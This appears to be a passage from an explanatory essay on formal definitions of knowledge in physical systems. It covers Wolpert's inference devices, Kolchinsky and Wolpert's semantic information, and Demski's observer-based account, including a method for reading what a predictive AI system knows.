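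The theory avoids logical omniscience because the device's answers must be correct throughout U, including histories outside W. Wolpert's example is a thermometer that detects only whether the temperature is ten degrees Celsius. When it correctly indicates ten degrees, its user knows the temperature. It follows that the temperature is above freezing, but the device does not know this in his sense. Its reading is the same at 5 degrees as at −5, so it does not reliably indicate whether the temperature is above freezing. Likewise, an agent that knows the product of two large primes may be unable to answer questions about the factors.

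Oddly, this means a device can know that two statements are both true without knowing that one of them is true, because it may be able to test only whether both are true. Wolpert accepts this and describes his theory as a strengthened form of inference, not a definition of the everyday word "knowledge".

### What no device can infer

No device can infer every quantity. Wolpert's proof takes the device's own answer as the quantity, so that Γ = Y. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because the correct answer is yes.

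Wolpert's limit would hold even with unlimited computing power or different laws of physics. He uses it against the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present state of the universe. Algorithmic mutual information has no corresponding limit, since every object has complete information about itself.

A second theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose one device, Bob, has to say whether the other, Alice, is answering yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. The theorem excludes only guaranteed correctness. Once there are probabilities, both devices can come arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

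### A complexity measure for questions

Wolpert also defines an analogue of Kolmogorov complexity, in which the setup takes the place of the program. The size of a setup x is −ln μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability of the histories in which it occurs. The inference complexity of Γ adds up the smallest setups that answer each question:

C(Γ) = Σ min { −ln μ(x) : setup x guarantees a correct answer about γ }, summed over every value γ.

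Suppose Γ has two values, and the device has one setup for each question. If each setup has probability one half, C(Γ) is 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. If one setup instead has probability one in a thousand, C(Γ) is about 6.9, although the device works the same way. The complexity measure therefore depends on a probability distribution, which the definition of inference had avoided. Wolpert suggests that one could justify such a distribution by treating it as the uncertainty of some agent, such as a scientist.

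This measure has its own invariance theorem. One device can emulate another if it can put the other into any setup while correctly answering questions about the other's answer. The emulating device's complexity for Γ then exceeds the other's by at most a constant times the number of values Γ can take. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the constant does not depend on the task.

The usual invariance theorem gives a bound in both directions because universal machines can emulate each other. Wolpert proves that no two inference devices can do so, and his theorem therefore gives a bound in only one direction. He sees this as an advantage, because a universe can contain at most one device that emulates all the others and infers every quantity under consideration, and such a device would provide a natural standard. But no such device exists if U contains more than three histories and every function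 of them counts as a quantity.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

An agent may be able to answer many questions that make no difference to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence. They test for it as follows:

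1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and specify a joint probability distribution p(x,y) over their initial states.
2. Let both run for a chosen time, τ, and measure the system's "viability", or degree of existence.
3. Return to the start and scramble the correlations by replacing p(x,y) with p(x)p(y). Each part keeps its own probabilities, but neither now carries information about the other.
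4. Run them again and compare the system's viability with the first result.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low Shannon entropy as their main measure of viability, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would leave it alive. A system whose final state is very uncertain is therefore unlikely to have survived. However, low entropy does not guarantee that a system has survived, or even that it is still the same system. They point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

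Three of their examples show how the test works. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble to dust within a year, so almost none of the information that rocks share with their fields affects their survival. Hurricanes depend on their surroundings much more, because they draw energy from warm oceans, but swapping them between similar stretches of warm ocean makes little difference to their survival after an hour. Birds that have hidden food and remember where are more likely to die within a year if someone moves them to random forests, so their memories contain semantic information.

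Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the amount of semantic information by scrambling only some of the correlations between a system and its environment. They group the environment's states and let the system keep information about which group the environment is in, but not which particular state. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that leaves the system's viability unchanged.

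In their simulation, food lies with equal probability in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. The agent and the food share log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach the three middle places immediately, so it does not need to distinguish between them. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle group:

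0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits have no effect on its survival.

This definition excludes the marks that light leaves on a computer's case and the unused recordings on Flint's crude go-kart. It also excludes an encrypted note about food that an agent carries but cannot decrypt in time, because scrambling the link between the note and the food makes no difference. Semantic information is one-directional. A bacterium that swims toward food has semantic information about the surrounding liquid, but the liquid is not expected to have any about the bacterium.

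The definition also counts harmful information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. Scrambling this information would help the bacterium, so the information has negative value. But an astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy would probably not count, because losing it would not shorten the astronomer's life. The definition is therefore too narrow to cover much of what people call knowledge.

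### The choices behind semantic information

An observer who is certain of the initial state causes the same trouble here as in Shannon's theory. Suppose the observer knows that the food is at the left end and that the agent will head there. The distribution then gives this pair of states probability one, so p(x,y) already equals p(x)p(y). Scrambling changes nothing, and the agent has no semantic information, even though it uses its memory to find the food.

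Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a version of their measure for individual states. In their simulation, it gives 2.32 bits when the food is at either end and the agent knows this, and about 0.74 bits when both the food and the agent's target are in the middle group. But these figures depend on the initial distribution, so they also change when the observer's probabilities change.

The scientist must also choose the boundary of the system, the time τ and the measure of viability. A bird's memory of its food stores may be essential over a year but irrelevant over a minute. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the boundary, time and distribution as generally "subjective" choices, but suggest picking those that maximize semantic information or its effect on viability. Searching over boundaries might even locate agents in a physical system, as Flint wanted, but they leave this for future work.

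Choosing the distribution in this way would remove the observer's beliefs, but the distribution would then describe the conditions in which information would help the system most, which may differ from those it actually faces. For the agent in the simulation, the distribution might always place the food at one of the two ends, even if the food in the agent's actual world is usually within reach.

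Other researchers have extended the method. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a model in which adding noise to a forager's senses does not affect its survival until the noise passes a threshold, after which survival steadily declines. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) drops the measure of viability and instead records how scrambling information changes the future path of the whole system. This avoids having to define survival for objects such as rocks, but it also removes the standard that separated useful information from information that merely has effects.

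### Accepting the observer

Abram Demski keeps the observer in his definition. He proposes that an object knows about something if the two have mutual information, and that anyone who attributes this knowledge to the object is saying that their own model of the world contains that mutual information. He deliberately applies this definition to every physical object, including rocks, and hopes to build more demanding kinds of knowledge on it.

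One such kind is information that helps an object achieve a goal. Demski gave the example of an event that slightly rearranges a sleeping person's cells. The cells now share information with the event, but it serves none of the person's goals if the person never notices the change. Flint welcomed the idea but replied that someone would have to define a goal.

Demski's essay *ELK Thought Dump* argues that judging knowledge always involves an observer. If Alice wants to know whether Bob's beliefs are true, she can compare them only with her own beliefs, not with reality itself. A formal theory that imagined an interpreter who sees reality directly would still have to specify what form that reality takes. The algorithmic definition faces a similar problem because someone has to describe the world as a string.

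To compare their beliefs, Alice and Bob need a shared description that does not depend on where either is standing. Demski calls this a third-person perspective. For example, "west" means the same to both, while "left" may not.

### Tracking the truth

*ELK Thought Dump* builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person knows a statement p if p is true, the person believes p, and the belief tracks the truth, meaning that the person would not believe p if it were false and would believe p if it were true.

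Demski interprets "would" using conditional probabilities instead of interventions. Suppose a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and concludes that the last one will fall. If someone then held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so the interventional reading implies that it did not know. With conditional probabilities, one asks what the predictor probably believes when the last domino stays up. In most such cases, nobody pushed the first domino, so the predictor did not expect the last one to fall.

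This answer depends on the observer's probabilities. Suppose the row has a hidden gap in 10 percent of cases, and the predictor always expects the last domino to fall after someone pushes the first. If an observer thinks someone pushes it half the time, the last domino stays up in 55 percent of cases, 50 percent because nobody pushes and 5 percent because a gap stops the fall. The predictor has a false belief only in that 5 percent, so its chance of a false belief when the last domino stays up is 5/55, or about 9 percent. For an observer who thinks someone pushes the first domino 99 percent of the time, the chance is 9.9/10.9, or about 91 percent. The two observers therefore disagree about whether the same predictor tracks the truth well.

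*ELK Thought Dump* describes a method for translating what a predictive AI system knows into terms people understand. The observer needs a model that assigns joint probabilities to the system's internal computation and to events such as "the diamond is still in the vault". The observer records the actual computation and updates the model on it, which gives a new probability for each event. The method works on a single run of the system, but its result depends on the observer's model.

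Demski admits that a good enough model may be very hard to obtain, because the system may describe the world using concepts unfamiliar to its observers. Their model would have to include such concepts and already connect them to diamonds and vaults. The observers would therefore have to solve one translation problem before they could use the model to solve another.

The amount of reasoning in the model is also difficult to choose. A logically omniscient observer could deduce consequences of the system's information that the system never worked out, and wrongly count them as its knowledge. An observer who reasoned too little could miss things the system did know. *ELK Thought Dump* offers no way to specify the right amount or to build a model that has it.

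### How the definitions compare

| Definition | What someone must supply | Does it cover single cases? | Do rocks know things? | Is the agent logically omniscient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic mutual information | A boundary, a coarse-graining and a universal machine | Yes | Yes | Nearly, because running time does not count |
| Inference devices | A set of possible histories, and variables that count as questions and answers | Yes, but the result depends on the other histories in the set | Not as intended, but a contrived choice of variables allows it | No |
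| Semantic information | A boundary, a time, a measure of viability and an initial distribution | Yes, but the result depends on the distribution | Almost nothing that affects their survival | No, because only information that affects survival in time counts |
| Demski's account | A model of the world with probabilities | Yes, relative to the model | Yes, if the model contains the mutual information | It depends on how much reasoning the model includes |

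The three rivals to the algorithmic definition all depend on what else could have happened, so they can exclude lucky matches such as the randomly drawn dot on a map.

Definitions that consider other cases require more information from outside the agent. For an inference device, someone must specify which other worlds are possible and how the agent would answer questions in each. Semantic information and Demski's account also require the probabilities of those worlds. Semantic information also depends on how losing information would affect the agent's survival.
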